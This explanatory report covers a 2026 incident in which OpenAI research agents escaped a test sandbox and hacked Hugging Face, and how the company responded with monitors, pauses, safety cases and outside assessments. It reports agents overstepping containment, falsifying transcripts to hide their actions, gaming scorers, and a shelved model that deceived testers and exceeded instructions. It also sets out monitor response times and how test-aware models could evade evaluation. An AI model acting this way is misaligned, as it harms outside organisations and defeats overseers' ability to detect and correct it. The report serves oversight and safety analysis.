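OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write as they work. The monitors covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not this test. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In a new evaluation, the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's standing instructions and the surrounding software.

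These results are good evidence that leaving out the public safeguards mattered, but weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what to look for and had improved its monitors on the kinds of behaviour it had found. The agents had also learned to tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries that hid what the agent had done, though only on a small scale.

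OpenAI's rules had also focused on release. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required safeguards against severe risks during development only if a model reached the "Critical" level. It could train and test a less capable model without them, as long as it had adequate safeguards in place before release.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and found that several Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and hacked into three organisations, starting in April. The Center for AI Safety reported in a later issue that Meta had since made a similar discovery, and that the UK AI Security Institute had found agents taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during cyber testing.

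### Pauses, monitors and offline training

OpenAI shut down the research prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Its other measures came over the next four months:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Announces that it has paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
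| 28 September | Publishes guidelines on safety cases for training |
| 23 October | Describes offline environments for training and testing |
| 18 November | Publishes an account of its safeguards from training to deployment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider monitoring that became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

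The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour. This response would have been fast enough in July, when days passed between the new message board and the attack, but a more capable group of agents might need less time.

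In November OpenAI described a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI's *Control Room*). The system is also designed to stop the output if it fails. Most of the delay now comes from noticing a problem and deciding how to respond.

The September pause was an early test of these changes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The monitoring worked better than it had in July, but containment failed again, two months after OpenAI began strengthening it.

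OpenAI now trains its research models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers by looking for ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should be separate. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before a model in training does. OpenAI does not claim that its barriers are impossible to breach. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

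The November account divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. OpenAI requires the model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Employees can find problems that laboratory tests missed, but the model they use can reach the internet and company systems. In July, OpenAI had reported replaying situations in which an internal model had misbehaved, this time with new monitors. The monitors caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity, though a replay can include only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already noticed.

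### What a safety case must argue

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases, as *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* points out. Besides listing the tests a system has passed, the developer has to explain why the results support its claim and under what conditions the claim holds.

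To argue that a training run will not cause serious harm outside the developer's systems, a developer could claim that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that the sandbox would contain it if it did, and that monitors would stop it in time if the sandbox failed. The developer would need evidence for each claim, and reasons to think that a single weakness would not undermine all three. For example, an agent that can alter its own transcript might both hide its escape and mislead the monitor.

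For the ExploitGym test, OpenAI could have made only a small part of this argument. It had deliberately weakened the refusals and was not running the monitors, so it would have had to show that the sandbox was secure by itself. Evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved well in ChatGPT would not have helped, because ChatGPT was a different setting with different safeguards.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

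Under the guidelines, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers should review the argument, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of training should answer for safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

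Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a model that turns out to be misaligned. If it wrote training data for another model or graded that model's answers, its faults may have spread.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder for one enthusiastic manager to push a run through. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, and they can weigh only the evidence they receive. In May, the team that noticed the agents' messages had evidence that the leaders responding to the July outage lacked.

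### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day OpenAI published its guidelines, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions.

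Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. Such an improvement would have made the faults more serious, because an agent that works alone for hours has more chances to exceed its instructions, and its user relies more on the agent's account of what it did.

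OpenAI had released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, but this time it gave up a planned release because of how the model behaved in tests. The decision is evidence that alignment tests can now stop a launch, although outsiders can't tell from the phrase "high levels" of deception how often the model deceived its testers or where OpenAI's limit lies. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra in its November account as one of several models it had held back when it needed more time to meet its standards. Holding a model back protects the public from that version only as long as the company also contains it internally.

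### Tests that a model recognises

An alignment test is useful only if the model behaves much the same during the test as it would elsewhere. The ExploitGym agents read about the benchmark online and planned their actions around what they thought the scorer would check. They were wrong, but a model that guesses correctly could choose to behave well only where its behaviour is being measured.

*Coding or Cheating?* describes models that identified a benchmark as a test and exploited it anyway. A model that detects signs of an alignment test may instead behave better than usual. In that case, a perfect score is weaker evidence of its usual behaviour than it appears.

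If a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 trials that all represent normal use, its true misbehaviour rate is unlikely to be much above 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 900 of them, only the other 100 show how it behaves without that suspicion. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would get through 100 trials without a fault about once in 21 attempts, so the same perfect score is compatible with a rate ten times as high.

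This way of counting is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave no differently. It can also miss cases, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Testers can make scenarios more realistic, or compare trials in which the model mentions a test with trials in which it doesn't. The comparison depends on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to get harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). A model that suspects a test usually has more reason to hide bad behaviour than to display it, so a failed alignment test, like GPT-6.1 Astra's, is often easier to interpret than a passed one.

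### What outside assessors may examine and publish

OpenAI invited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its launch. After the Hugging Face incident, it gave a much smaller group deeper access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The company had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to give them data they had noticed was missing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

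OpenAI also limited the researchers to examining the agents' behaviour up to 13 July. They could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the warnings in May did not reach the right people. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admitted that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators.

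Their findings still corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, which is a strong argument for such access. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

On 16 November OpenAI announced a more regular arrangement with METR and three other organisations that study AI systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for secure work on OpenAI's premises, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes. The assessors publish their own findings, but they work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can be reasonable when a report describes a weakness that OpenAI has not yet fixed, but it can also keep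 a damaging finding from the public until after a model's release.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that agents escaped their test environments in at least 80 incidents, and is asking a court to order safeguards. In Congress, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. It would also require them to report serious incidents, but only those that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and would not have required OpenAI to report it.
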